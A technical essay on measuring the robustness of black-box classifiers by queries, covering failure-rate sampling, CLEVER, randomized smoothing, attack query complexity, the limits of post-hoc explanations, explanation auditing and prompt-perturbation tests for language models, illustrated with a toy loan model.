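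In higher dimensions, random queries are very unlikely to hit a small defect. A ball of radius 0.02 fills only about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of a ten-dimensional box of side 1, so a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 10¹⁷ queries, or some 3,600 years at a million queries per second. A ball that small is negligible if the changes to the input really are random, but it may matter a great deal if an attacker chooses them, and random sampling is then the wrong test.

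### Estimating rare failures

Some failures are too rare for plain sampling but still worth measuring, for example when a model makes billions of decisions. If the noise around the loan applicant is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.03, the failure rate is about 3 in 10 billion, and plain sampling would need about 10 billion queries for a good chance of seeing one failure. Rare-event methods need fewer queries because they sample more heavily where failures are likely, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

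Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q that produces more failures. Each failure at a point z counts as D(z)/q(z) instead of 1, and the average over all draws estimates the original failure rate. The method needs only labels, but the assessor has to know roughly where the failures are. If a counterfactual search has already found (1.2, 1), the assessor can centre the same Gaussian there. About 200 of 1,000 queries then land in the disc, and the estimate of 3 in 10 billion has a standard error of about 15%. The estimate would almost certainly leave out a second defect elsewhere, because the queries are concentrated near that point.

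Multilevel splitting needs no known failure, but it does need numerical scores:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and keep the 10% with the lowest scores.
2. Make small random moves from those inputs, accepting them in such a way that the new inputs follow D restricted to scores below the cut-off.
3. Keep the lowest 10% again, and repeat until at least 10% of the inputs have a different label.
4. Multiply the shares kept in each round by the final share of failures.

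When the loan model without its disc is tested under noise of standard deviation 0.2, its failure rate is about 4 in a million. Splitting takes about six rounds, or 6,000 queries, to estimate this rate, with a standard error that is at best about 22% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 5 million queries to reach the same standard error.

With the disc restored and the noise back at 0.03, splitting estimates the rate at about 10⁻¹⁹⁵, when the true rate is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The scores near the disc do not fall towards it, so each round moves the samples towards the linear boundary instead. Splitting works only if the score starts to fall before the label changes. If an interface returns only labels, there is no score to follow, and the method reduces to plain sampling.

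### Modelling the changes an application will see

All these estimates depend on D, which the examples so far have assumed. Scher and Trügler (2022) argue in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* that D should describe the errors expected in a particular application, and that it may differ from one input to the next. For instance, a temperature sensor may be noisier on hot days, and a percentage cannot go above 100. In their example, an insurer's model rejects a customer. If the customer objects, the insurer would like to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision. It could also send the less robust decisions to a person for review.

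Their method simply samples from this custom distribution. For numerical features, they suggest a Gaussian whose covariance matrix describes which errors tend to occur together. For a categorical feature, a table gives the probability that each value is mistakenly recorded as another. The method also works for a model that predicts a number, if the assessor sets a threshold for how large a change counts as a failure.

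They developed it as an alternative to Sharma and colleagues' distance-based score, disputing the claim that the score is a generic measure of robustness. The distance to the nearest counterfactual does not capture the shape of the decision boundary. Suppose a model approves people only if two features both exceed their thresholds, and each feature has independent Gaussian errors. The failure rate is 16% for a person one standard deviation above one threshold and far above the other, but 29% for a person one standard deviation above both, although the nearest counterfactual is equally far away in each case.

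The distance also doesn't account for the direction of the errors, which matters even for a linear model. In the loan model without the disc, the applicant's L2 distance to the boundary is 0.89. Errors of standard deviation 0.5 flip the decision 2.3% of the time when they are in x₁ alone, but only 0.003% of the time when they are in x₂ alone.

Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on a random forest for the Iris flower data and a neural network for the Ionosphere radar data, using 10,000 samples per input. The measures ranked the inputs differently, and how closely they agreed depended on the assumed size of the noise. Replacing independent noise with correlated noise changed the failure rates on the Iris data but made little difference on the Ionosphere data.

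Their most realistic test was a network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria will be below 10 km. The weather data include ten alternative versions of each hour, and the spread among them gives each prediction its own noise distribution. Most predictions hardly ever changed under this noise, and none had a failure rate above 50%. The second finding is less informative than it sounds, because with Gaussian noise centred on the input and a flat decision boundary, the failure rate can never exceed 50%. Scher and Trügler nevertheless present it as something that counterfactual distances could not have revealed. Ten versions are also too few for ten variables, because the resulting covariance matrix always has at least one direction with no noise. The test therefore does not measure the model's sensitivity in that direction.

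Repeating each calculation 20 times gave correlations above 0.999 between runs, so 10,000 samples were enough to rank the predictions. However, if none of an input's samples fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still 0.03%.

Sampling can estimate a failure rate even when inputs have many features, because the standard error depends on n and p, not on the number of features. Zhang and colleagues measured such rates for images with 3,072 numbers each. Scher and Trügler say that the method suits only inputs with few dimensions because samples cannot explore a large space, but this limit applies to searching for the nearest failure, not to estimating the rate. With many features, the main difficulty is writing down a believable distribution of errors.

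### How many queries detect an effect

A small number of queries can show whether a feature matters if the model's output cannot change too quickly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP-style attributions cannot reliably show this, and they give a test that queries the model instead. They assume that the model is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. The assessor wants to know whether raising one feature by up to δ can raise the output by at least ε or never raises it. The test queries the model at n random points in that range and reports an effect if any output is higher than at the starting point.

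The test never raises a false alarm. Their theorem states that it detects a real effect with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If the output rises by ε at some point, it must be above its starting value everywhere within ε/L of that point, so any query in this interval of width 2ε/L will reveal the rise.

If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and five queries together have a more than 90% chance. When ten features vary together, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues report that roughly 20,000 queries are then enough for a 90% chance of detection (the formula gives 22,000).

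But the proof does not account for effects at the edge of the range. A model that is flat up to 0.04 and then rises with slope 1 reaches 0.01 at 0.05. Queries can detect the effect in only a fifth of the range, because the rest of the interval lies outside the range. The correct chance per query is ε/(Lδ), so one feature requires 11 queries instead of five, and ten features require about 22 million instead of 22,000.

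An evenly spaced grid avoids this problem. If the assessor divides the range into three equal parts and queries the middle of each, no point is more than 0.0083 from a query, so the queries are certain to detect an effect of 0.01. For ten features, with distance measured as the largest change in any one feature, the same grid has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points and is also certain to detect the effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a minimum number of queries that any querying strategy needs. In the ten-feature example, a 90% detection rate with no false alarms takes at least 920 queries. Halving the effect to 0.005 raises this minimum to almost 9 million, so these guarantees are practical only when there are few features or the effects are large.

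They also depend on L, which the assessor doesn't know. For the loan model, no value of L works because the score jumps at the edge of the disc.

### CLEVER and the search for a lower bound

A valid L would also give a lower bound on the robustness radius. If the applicant's score is 2 and the score can fall by at most L per unit of distance, the label cannot change within 2/L. CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tries to estimate L near an input from sampled gradients. For an input x₀ with predicted class c and another class j, it works as follows:

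1. Let g(x) be the score of class c minus the score of class j.
2. Choose 1,024 random points in a ball of radius R around x₀, compute the gradient of g at each, and record the largest gradient norm (in the dual norm).
3. Do this for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
5. Return g(x₀)/L or R, whichever is smaller.

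The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the rescaled maximum of a large batch converges to a fixed distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families, of which the reverse Weibull suits gradients with an upper limit. Weng and colleagues found that a standard goodness-of-fit test rarely rejected the reverse Weibull. This result supports the choice only weakly, because such tests are least sensitive at the extreme end of a distribution, which is the part CLEVER uses.

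They compared the scores with the distances at which the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the label. These are L2 distances for 100 ImageNet images with a random target class:

| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average distance reached by the attack | Images with a CLEVER score above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |

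A lower bound can never exceed the distance to a known failure, but CLEVER's score did for 23% of the Inception-v3 images, so it was wrong as a bound for those images. Weng and colleagues reply that these errors were small. The true share of errors may be higher, because the attack doesn't always find the nearest failure. For L-infinity distance, the score never exceeded the attack distance, but it was roughly ten times smaller on average.

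Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Under gradient masking, a model's gradients are uninformative, often because a defence has flattened them, but the model is still easy to fool. Attacks that follow gradients then fail, so the model looks robust. Goodfellow shows that CLEVER, which was designed not to depend on attacks, also overestimates the robustness of such models.

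*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) answers part of this objection. CLEVER uses a network's raw scores, so it avoids the flattening caused by converting them to probabilities. It also samples many points, so some will probably fall outside any small region with masked gradients. The paper accepts that rounding the input inside the network is still a concern, because it turns the score into a step function. Using raw scores and many samples gives good reasons to expect fewer errors, but the estimate is still not a bound, so Goodfellow's objection stands.

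CLEVER needs gradients, but an assessor with query access sees only the model's outputs. The assessor can estimate a gradient, usually by changing one feature at a time by a small step h and dividing the change in score by h. With d features, this takes d + 1 queries per gradient, so CLEVER's 512,000 gradients would take 1.5 million queries for the loan model and about 1.6 billion for a single CIFAR-10 image. If the interface returns probabilities, the assessor can recover the difference in raw scores by taking the logarithm of their ratio. If it rounds the probabilities to two decimal places, most small steps produce no change, and the model looks far more robust than it is.

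On the loan model, CLEVER would fail even with exact gradients. The gradient is (2, 1) outside the disc and zero inside it, so the estimate of L is √5 and the CLEVER score is 0.89, while the true radius is 0.18. If the jump were instead a steep slope spread over a ring 0.001 wide around the disc, the gradient there would be about 2,500. If CLEVER sampled a ball of radius 0.5, about 80 of its 512,000 sample points would land in the ring, and the CLEVER score would drop to roughly 0.0008. This lower bound is safe but too small to be useful, because the formula assumes that the model's output could fall that steeply all the way from the applicant.

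CLEVER has no numerical limit on its error, so *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) is too generous in listing this approach among methods with statistical guarantees, which it defines as having such a limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) says that CLEVER scales to large networks and often gives tight estimates, but does not provide formal certificates. The methods it reviews that do give strong guarantees, such as LipSDP and LipMIP, work from the network's weights and take much more computation. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, even with access to the weights.

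### Randomized smoothing certifies a different model

There is one way to get a guaranteed radius from labels alone, but the guarantee applies to a modified model. Randomized smoothing replaces the original model f with a smoothed model that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns f's most common label. If that label has probability at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed model's label cannot change within an L2 distance of

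σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this form of the result in 2019. It makes no assumption about f, and the number of features does not appear in the formula.

For the loan applicant and σ = 0.1, about 27 of 10,000 noisy copies land in the disc. The assessor can then be 95% confident that "approve" has a probability of at least 99.6%, which certifies a radius of about 0.27 for the smoothed model. The original model declines applicants only 0.18 away, but the smoothed model approves even an applicant at the centre of the disc, because only 2% of that applicant's noisy copies stay inside it.

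Reporting 0.27 as the radius of the original model would therefore be a serious error. For the original model, the certificate guarantees only that the failure rate under this noise stays below 50% for every starting point within 0.27. This rules out a large region of declines nearby, but a small one could still exist. To get the full guarantee, a lender would have to use the smoothed model for its actual decisions, which would take thousands of queries per decision.

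### Limits on what an attacker can find

An assessor who searches for failures and finds none wants to know whether the search was long enough. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies the smallest number of queries that any attacker would need. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution, but not the training examples. After q yes-or-no queries, the attacker must choose a change of limited size for every input. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge of the model could cause.

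The main theorem rests on counting. The answers to q yes-or-no questions can lead to at most 2^q different attacks. If no single attack works on more than a share s of the models that training might have produced, and the attacker must succeed with probability 1 − κ, then

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

If s is one in a million and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Models that vary a lot with the training sample are therefore harder to attack.

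For a nearest-neighbour classifier on data from two parallel line segments, the required number of queries provably grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Each point's label depends only on nearby examples, so querying one region reveals little about another. For networks with quadratic activations and data on two spheres, the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the dimension.

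These results apply to attacks on a whole population of inputs, and an attacker may need far fewer queries to fool the model on a single input. They also give only minimum numbers of queries, so a search that exceeds the minimum and finds no failures does not prove that the model is robust. The results are more useful as a warning against relying on small searches. For example, if an assessor makes 500 queries to a nearest-neighbour model trained on a million records, finding few failures is weak evidence of robustness.

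### Choosing between tests and explanations

Direct tests are often no more expensive than explanations:

| Method | Output needed | Example of cost | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | scores | 5,000 queries | a direction, and a distance without a guarantee |
| Counterfactual search | labels | up to 30 million queries per image (CERTIFAI) | an upper bound on the radius |
| Random sampling | labels | 1,000 queries | a failure rate below 0.3%, if none fail |
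| Importance sampling | labels and a known failure | 1,000 queries | the rate of very rare failures near that point |
| Multilevel splitting | scores | 6,000 queries | the rate of rare failures that the score gives warning of |
| Grid with a known L | scores | 59,049 queries for ten features | certain detection of an effect of a chosen size |
| CLEVER | precise scores | 1.6 billion queries for a small image | an estimate of the radius without a guarantee |
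| Randomized smoothing | labels | 10,000 queries | a guaranteed radius for the smoothed model |

Random sampling is the obvious way to estimate a failure rate, and no explanation improves on it unless failures are rare. The assessor may not need extra queries, because fitting a linear surrogate to 5,000 noisy copies of an input already requires the model's output on each copy. If the noise follows D and none of the labels changed, the failure rate is below 0.06% with 95% confidence.

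Explanations help most with rare failures and with the radius, where the assessor needs to know where to look. A counterfactual can supply the centre for importance sampling, and a suspicious feature in a decision tree can show which few features to search on a grid. But a misleading explanation can spoil the test. The surrogate for the loan model points towards (0.2, 0.6), and an assessor who concentrated all the samples there would almost never find the disc. Drawing a share of the samples, perhaps half, from D itself is safer. With half, the test needs at most twice as many queries as plain sampling, and it can still find failures that the explanation missed.

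## What an explanation can prove about nearby inputs

An explanation on its own usually proves nothing about how a model treats nearby inputs. To get a guarantee, the assessor must already know something about the model, typically a limit on how fast its score can change, which is itself a claim about robustness. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out this dependence for the main explanation methods in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, revised in 2026 as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* Their results cover gradients, anchors and counterfactuals as well as SHAP and similar attributions, which are the only methods covered by the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

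### What counts as informative

If the assessor knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as linear functions or decision trees of depth ten, then seeing the model's score at an input x₀ rules out every function in the class with a different score there. Seeing the explanation also rules out the functions that would have produced a different explanation.

We draw n random inputs from the data. Each remaining function assigns them a list of n scores. The explanation is informative if, for large enough n, there is a positive probability that it rules out a list that was possible before. It is uninformative if, for every n and practically any draw, every list that was possible before stays possible.

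To be informative, an explanation must rule out some predictions, not just some functions. A decision tree is flat almost everywhere, so learning that its slope at x₀ is zero rules out only trees that split exactly at x₀. Moving such a split slightly gives a tree with the same scores on the random inputs, so the slope rules out no predictions. An explanation that only repeats the model's score is also uninformative, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

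Linear models are the easy case. If the assessor knows that the loan model is linear, its score of 2 at (1, 1) and its slopes of 2 in x₁ and 1 in x₂ are enough to show that it is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. The assessor can then calculate its prediction for any other input.

Now let the class contain every differentiable function that stays within 0.001 of some linear function. One member is

2x₁ + x₂ − 1 + 0.001 sin(4000(1 − x₁)).

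Its score stays within 0.001 of the linear rule's and is also 2 for the applicant, but its slope in x₁ at that point is −2 instead of 2. Other wiggles could produce any other slope, so the slope at one point gives no information about the overall trend. The proof starts with any function in the class that has the right score at x₀, and any finite random sample. The sample almost surely leaves a small empty ball around x₀. Bending the function inside that ball can give it the reported slope at x₀ without changing any sampled score.

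This is a weakness of slopes rather than of queries. Raising x₁ by 1 changes a wiggly score by the underlying weight, give or take 0.002, so three well-spaced queries recover both weights almost exactly. This works only because the assessor already knows that the model is within 0.001 of a linear function everywhere. Queries alone cannot establish such a limit on a surrogate's largest error.

### Results for each method

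| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with bounded slope; all polynomials | functions with bounded slope that also cannot change too fast; polynomials of bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP (interventional) | trees of unlimited depth; sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
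| Anchor with precision of 100% | | trees of any depth |
| Ordinary counterfactual | trees of unlimited depth; continuous or differentiable functions | trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions, if the score at the counterfactual is also known |
| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

Bounding the slope doesn't make the gradient at x₀ informative about nearby inputs, because a slope that stays between −5 and 5 can still swing from one to the other over an arbitrarily short distance. If the slope can change only gradually, it stays close to its value at x₀ within some small neighbourhood, which restricts the scores there.

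SHAP values depend on the model's average score and on its scores at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost surely contains no such point. A deep tree can therefore use tiny leaves to assign any scores to the sampled points, with changes elsewhere that keep the average and the SHAP values the same. Even for sums of one-feature trees, a SHAP value gives the height of a curve at only one point and doesn't determine the rest of the curve.

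Correlated features make the problem worse. When two features are always equal in the data, SHAP can be uninformative even for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid. This is because SHAP values depend on combinations of features that never occur, and the model's outputs for those combinations can be anything without affecting a real prediction.

If an anchor has 95% precision, the model can predict a different label on 5% of the region. In a deep tree, those exceptions can lie around any finite set of points. An anchor with 100% precision has no exceptions, so the assessor knows the label across the whole region, but sampling cannot confirm that the precision is exactly 100%.

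An ordinary counterfactual establishes the label at only one point, and a flexible model could assign any label to the inputs around it. The nearest counterfactual also proves that every input closer to x₀ has the original label, so its distance from x₀ is the robustness radius. As a compromise, Günther and colleagues tried finding the nearest label change along a single feature, but found it uninformative for complex models. Changing one feature of x₀ at a time reaches only a negligible part of the input space.

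The 2025 title is therefore slightly overstated, because perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative even for arbitrarily deep trees. But both are already robustness guarantees, which someone has to establish before using them as explanations.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help much. All the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a flexible model can satisfy each one within its own tiny region. The exception is overlapping anchors. Suppose an anchor with 80% precision covers 100 people and lies inside another that covers 200 people with 90% precision. The predicted label then applies to 80 people in the smaller anchor and 180 in the larger one, so the 100 people who are only in the larger anchor must all get that label. This works only if both precisions are exact, and those 100 people do not include x₀.

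### A bound gives a radius without any explanation

As in CLEVER, dividing the score by a limit on how fast it can change gives a radius. If the score at x₀ is m, with m positive, and L is a valid limit per unit of distance, then

ρ(x₀) ≥ m/L.

Weng and colleagues picture this as a cone of slope L with its tip at x₀. The score must stay inside the cone, so it cannot reach zero before the cone's edge does. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls a version of this bound the standard robustness certificate.

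For the loan applicant, L = 5 would guarantee a radius of 2/5 = 0.40. That guarantee is false for the actual model, which declines an applicant only 0.18 away. An assessor could refute L = 5 with two queries. The model scores 2.34 at (1.17, 1) and −0.1 at (1.19, 1), so the score falls by 2.44 over a distance of 0.02, and L would have to be at least 122. But an assessor who never queries the disc has no reason to doubt that L = 5.

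Queries can refute a proposed L but cannot confirm it. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every input, because L is the steepest change anywhere. Sampling can give a lower confidence bound. The paper suggests using this bound as an estimate of L and tuning it to exceed the true L more often, but Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER, that an estimated bound may be wrong, also applies here.

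A valid L therefore has to come from a source other than queries. A developer might disclose one or, as some researchers have done, build the network so that L cannot exceed 1. In 2024, Dhurandhar and colleagues knew of no method that certifies the original model's robustness from queries alone.

Knowing the class of model can also be enough to certify robustness with a limited number of queries that return only labels. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, find that this is possible for some classes of model and kinds of change, but that some simple classes would need an unlimited number of queries. Giving the certifier some tolerance makes certification possible in more cases, but not in all.

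For a linear classifier with two features, the number of queries needed depends on the shape of the region of allowed changes. If the region is a square around x₀, four queries at the corners show whether the label changes anywhere inside, because a straight boundary cannot enter the square without cutting off a corner. If the region is a circle, no fixed number of label queries is always enough, because the boundary may pass arbitrarily close to the circle without touching it. The four corners certify nothing if the model is not linear. In the loan example, all four corners of a square of side 1 around the applicant return "approve", even though the disc lies inside the square.

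### What the explanation adds to a bound

Once the assessor has a valid bound, an explanation can extend the guarantee. A gradient of size a at x₀ helps if the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance. An inequality in the proofs of Günther and colleagues then limits the change in score over a distance r to

ar + βr²/2.

Setting this equal to m and solving for r gives a guaranteed radius of (√(a² + 2βm) − a)/β. If L is also known, the score can never fall faster than L per unit, and using both limits gives a better result when β is large. For an applicant with a score of 2, a gradient of size √5 and L = 5, the guarantees are:

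| Limit β on the change in slope | Guaranteed L2 radius |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 0 (a linear model) | 0.89 |

The gradient nearly doubles the assessor's existing radius of 0.40 if there is a strict limit on β, but adds nothing if β is unlimited.

The limit on β need not hold everywhere. A developer could report the gradient together with a ball around x₀ and a value of β that is valid inside it. Günther and colleagues call this a locally stable explanation and prove that it is informative even when the class of models limits only the slope. Around the loan applicant, the slope is constant out to a distance of 0.18. A developer who certified this for a ball of radius 0.17 would prove that the label holds throughout the ball, and 0.17 is almost the true radius. Here the stability of the explanation supports a claim about the model's robustness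 because it holds at every point in the ball. The stability scores that most papers report come from samples, so they don't establish this.

A counterfactual can tighten the upper bound on the applicant's radius. Suppose L = 5 is valid and the search returns (0, 0), where the score is −1. By the same cone argument, the model declines everyone within 1/5 = 0.2 of that point, so the upper bound falls from 1.41 to 1.21 without another query.

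The gain is largest when the assessor knows that the model is very simple. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that changing only that feature can change the label. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs get different labels, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

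If the model is linear and its owner truthfully returns the nearest counterfactual, one query is enough to tell which features the model uses. The step from an input to its nearest counterfactual is parallel to the weight vector, so the model uses a feature exactly when that feature changes. In the loan example without the disc, the applicant's step is (−0.8, −0.4), and both features change. With the disc restored, the nearest counterfactual is (1.18, 1) and only x₁ changes, so an auditor who believed the model was linear would wrongly conclude that it ignores x₂.

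Other explanations help less. In the worst case, anchors for a linear classifier save no queries, because every point in the anchor can lie where it adds no information about the boundary. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, however, typical anchors significantly reduced the number of queries. When the owner of a decision tree reveals the path behind each prediction, the worst-case number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes, though the average was considerably lower.

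### How much the theory settles

The definition of "uninformative" depends on whether an explanation rules out a pattern of predictions with certainty, which suits some robustness claims better than others. Suppose an anchor has 95% precision, and the assessor draws 20 random people who satisfy it. The probability that the model gives all 20 the opposite label is about 10⁻²⁶. Under the theory, this pattern is still possible, because some deep tree has its exceptions in exactly those 20 places. An assessor who wants a local failure rate can ignore that tree and get the rate directly from the anchor's precision. Günther and colleagues leave arguments that hold only with high probability to future work.

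The definition also ignores single points, because a random sample almost never hits them. It therefore counts an ordinary counterfactual as uninformative about a complex model, even though the counterfactual gives an upper bound on the robustness radius.

Conversely, calling an explanation "informative" can guarantee very little. For trees of depth ten, the proof that SHAP is informative relies on a sample with points in about a thousand tiny boxes, arranged so that a tree has to use all 1,024 of its leaves. The definition requires only that such a sample have positive probability, but this probability is too small for the sample ever to occur in practice. Günther and colleagues note that being informative is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and that their theory does not measure how much information an explanation gives.

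A more serious objection is that real models may be far simpler than their class allows. A neural network could in principle change sharply around every input, but training may well produce one that is smooth around most inputs, and its gradient would then be a good guide to nearby outputs. As with the impossibility theorem, though, the assessor cannot tell from the explanation whether the model is smooth. Evidence that networks trained in a certain way tend to be smooth would help, but this is again evidence about robustness and has to come from somewhere other than the explanation.

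The theorems cover tabular data and assume that each explanation is computed exactly. Approximating an uninformative explanation doesn't make it informative, and the approximation can be worse than the exact version. According to *The Query Channel* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP may fail to recover a simple and valid explanation even when one exists, because switching random features on and off may not convey enough information about it.

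### Checking explanations that someone else supplies

The company that makes a decision often also supplies the explanation. It controls both the model and the explanation method, so it could give explanations that merely look good. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how much data an outsider would need to detect this.

Their auditor receives n records drawn at random from the population, with the model's label and an explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a region around the record and a simple classifier that should match the model there. For an anchor, the region is a box and the classifier always returns the same label, while for a gradient the region is a small ball and the classifier is linear. An explanation counts as bad if its classifier disagrees with the model on at least a share γ of the people in the region. The auditor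 has to estimate the share of bad explanations.

To judge an explanation, the auditor needs other records that fall inside its region. The decisive quantity is therefore the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with fewer than roughly 1/λ records, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with about

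1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

records, leaving out constants and logarithms, where ε₁ is the relative tolerance on γ and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimated share. If every region covers at least 1% of the population and γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1, this is about a million records.

Regions can cover even less of the population when there are many features. In one example, the population lies on three concentric spheres and the model gives the middle one a different label. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That is at most about one person in 20,000 with 10 features, and one in 31 billion with 23 features, as in the HELOC credit data. Finding records inside a region is much easier when there are few features. A ball of radius 0.17 around the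 loan applicant contains about 2% of past applicants, so about 20 of 1,000 records would fall inside it.

These results apply to an auditor who cannot choose the inputs, such as a group of customers who pool their decisions. An assessor with query access can check a single explanation however small λ is, by generating inputs inside its region and counting matching labels, as when testing an anchor's precision. The generated inputs have to resemble the people who would really fall in the region. SHAP values can't be checked this way because they don't come with a region or a local classifier.

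Passing the audit would not establish robustness either, because a pass limits only the average disagreement within a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data.

*ExpProof* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, to show that LIME explanations of confidential models were computed correctly. This could stop a lender from inventing explanations, but it would not make a LIME explanation of a complicated model any more informative about nearby applicants.

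## Applying these methods to language models

Every robustness radius so far depends on a distance between inputs, and text has no obvious distance measure. Suppose the lender replaces the toy loan model with a large language model, which reads a written description of the applicant and writes a reply. The reply may run to several paragraphs and differ each time the model runs, and many interfaces return only the text, without probabilities. The assessor has to decide what counts as a small change to the prompt and what counts as a change in the answer, then estimate how much of that change is due to chance.

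### What counts as a small change to a text

One option is to keep the idea of distance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) starts from the change in output per unit of change in a word, as the change in the word shrinks to zero. This limit doesn't exist for text because a word can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, so the paper instead replaces each word with its nearest neighbours in an embedding, where words with similar uses lie close together. But "approved" and "declined" appear in similar sentences, so they may also be neighbours, even though swapping them should change the answer.

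It is safer to define a small change by its meaning. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. They use four kinds:

- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces and split words;
- padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt;
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase;
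- paraphrases.

A language model checked samples of every kind of prompt change, and three experts also checked those most likely to damage the meaning. The changed prompt kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

The rest of the test has to stay fixed too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Some rewordings are clearly harmless, such as "Compare", "You should compare" and "Your task is to compare", which *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists as variants of one instruction. Others are debatable. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of the alien creatures that models describe, and one of its rewordings says the creature "evolved" on its planet, so a model that responds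 to that word may simply be following the prompt.

Given a set of acceptable changes, we can use the local failure rate as before. For example, we might claim that at most 1% of the rewordings produced by a stated procedure change the lender's decision. The procedure matters as much as the noise distribution did for the loan model. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, and they note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Applicants who write in a hurry would produce a different distribution of wordings.

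### Separating the wording from chance

Suppose the model approves an applicant 90% of the time when given the same prompt repeatedly. Two runs will give different decisions with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. An assessor who ran each wording once would therefore report a failure rate of about 18% even if the wording had no effect. Turning off random sampling helps, but *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites evidence that hosted models' outputs can still vary in settings where people expect them to be identical.

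The remedy is to run every version many times, including a second batch of the original as a control. Here are invented results for one applicant:

| Prompt | Approvals in 50 runs | p-value against the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | – |
| Original, second batch | 44 | 1.00 |
| Same facts as a bulleted list | 43 | 0.76 |
| Extra sentence about the applicant's dog | 30 | 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the wording makes no difference. To calculate it, the assessor pools the 100 answers from two rows and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 50. With three comparisons, a cautious threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and only the sentence about the dog has a p-value below it.

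"Approve" is still the most common answer in every row. An assessor who recorded only that answer would find no failure, even though mentioning a dog raised the chance of a refusal from 10% to 40%. The assessor therefore has to state whether the robustness claim covers the most common answer or the probability of each answer. The result for the bulleted list doesn't show that formatting is harmless. With 50 runs, an approval rate near 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a drop of several points could go unnoticed.

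Comparing long answers requires a measure of similarity. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) collect a batch of answers to each prompt and convert them to embeddings. They then compare the similarities among answers to the original prompt with the similarities between those answers and the answers to the altered prompt. To get a p-value, they shuffle the answers between the two batches, which takes no further queries. Shuffling the similarities instead would give an invalid p-value, because two similarities that involve the same answer are correlated.

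This test detects only differences that the embedding captures. Two letters that differ by the word "not" may have almost identical embeddings, so for loan decisions it is better to extract the decision from each letter first and count how often each one occurs.

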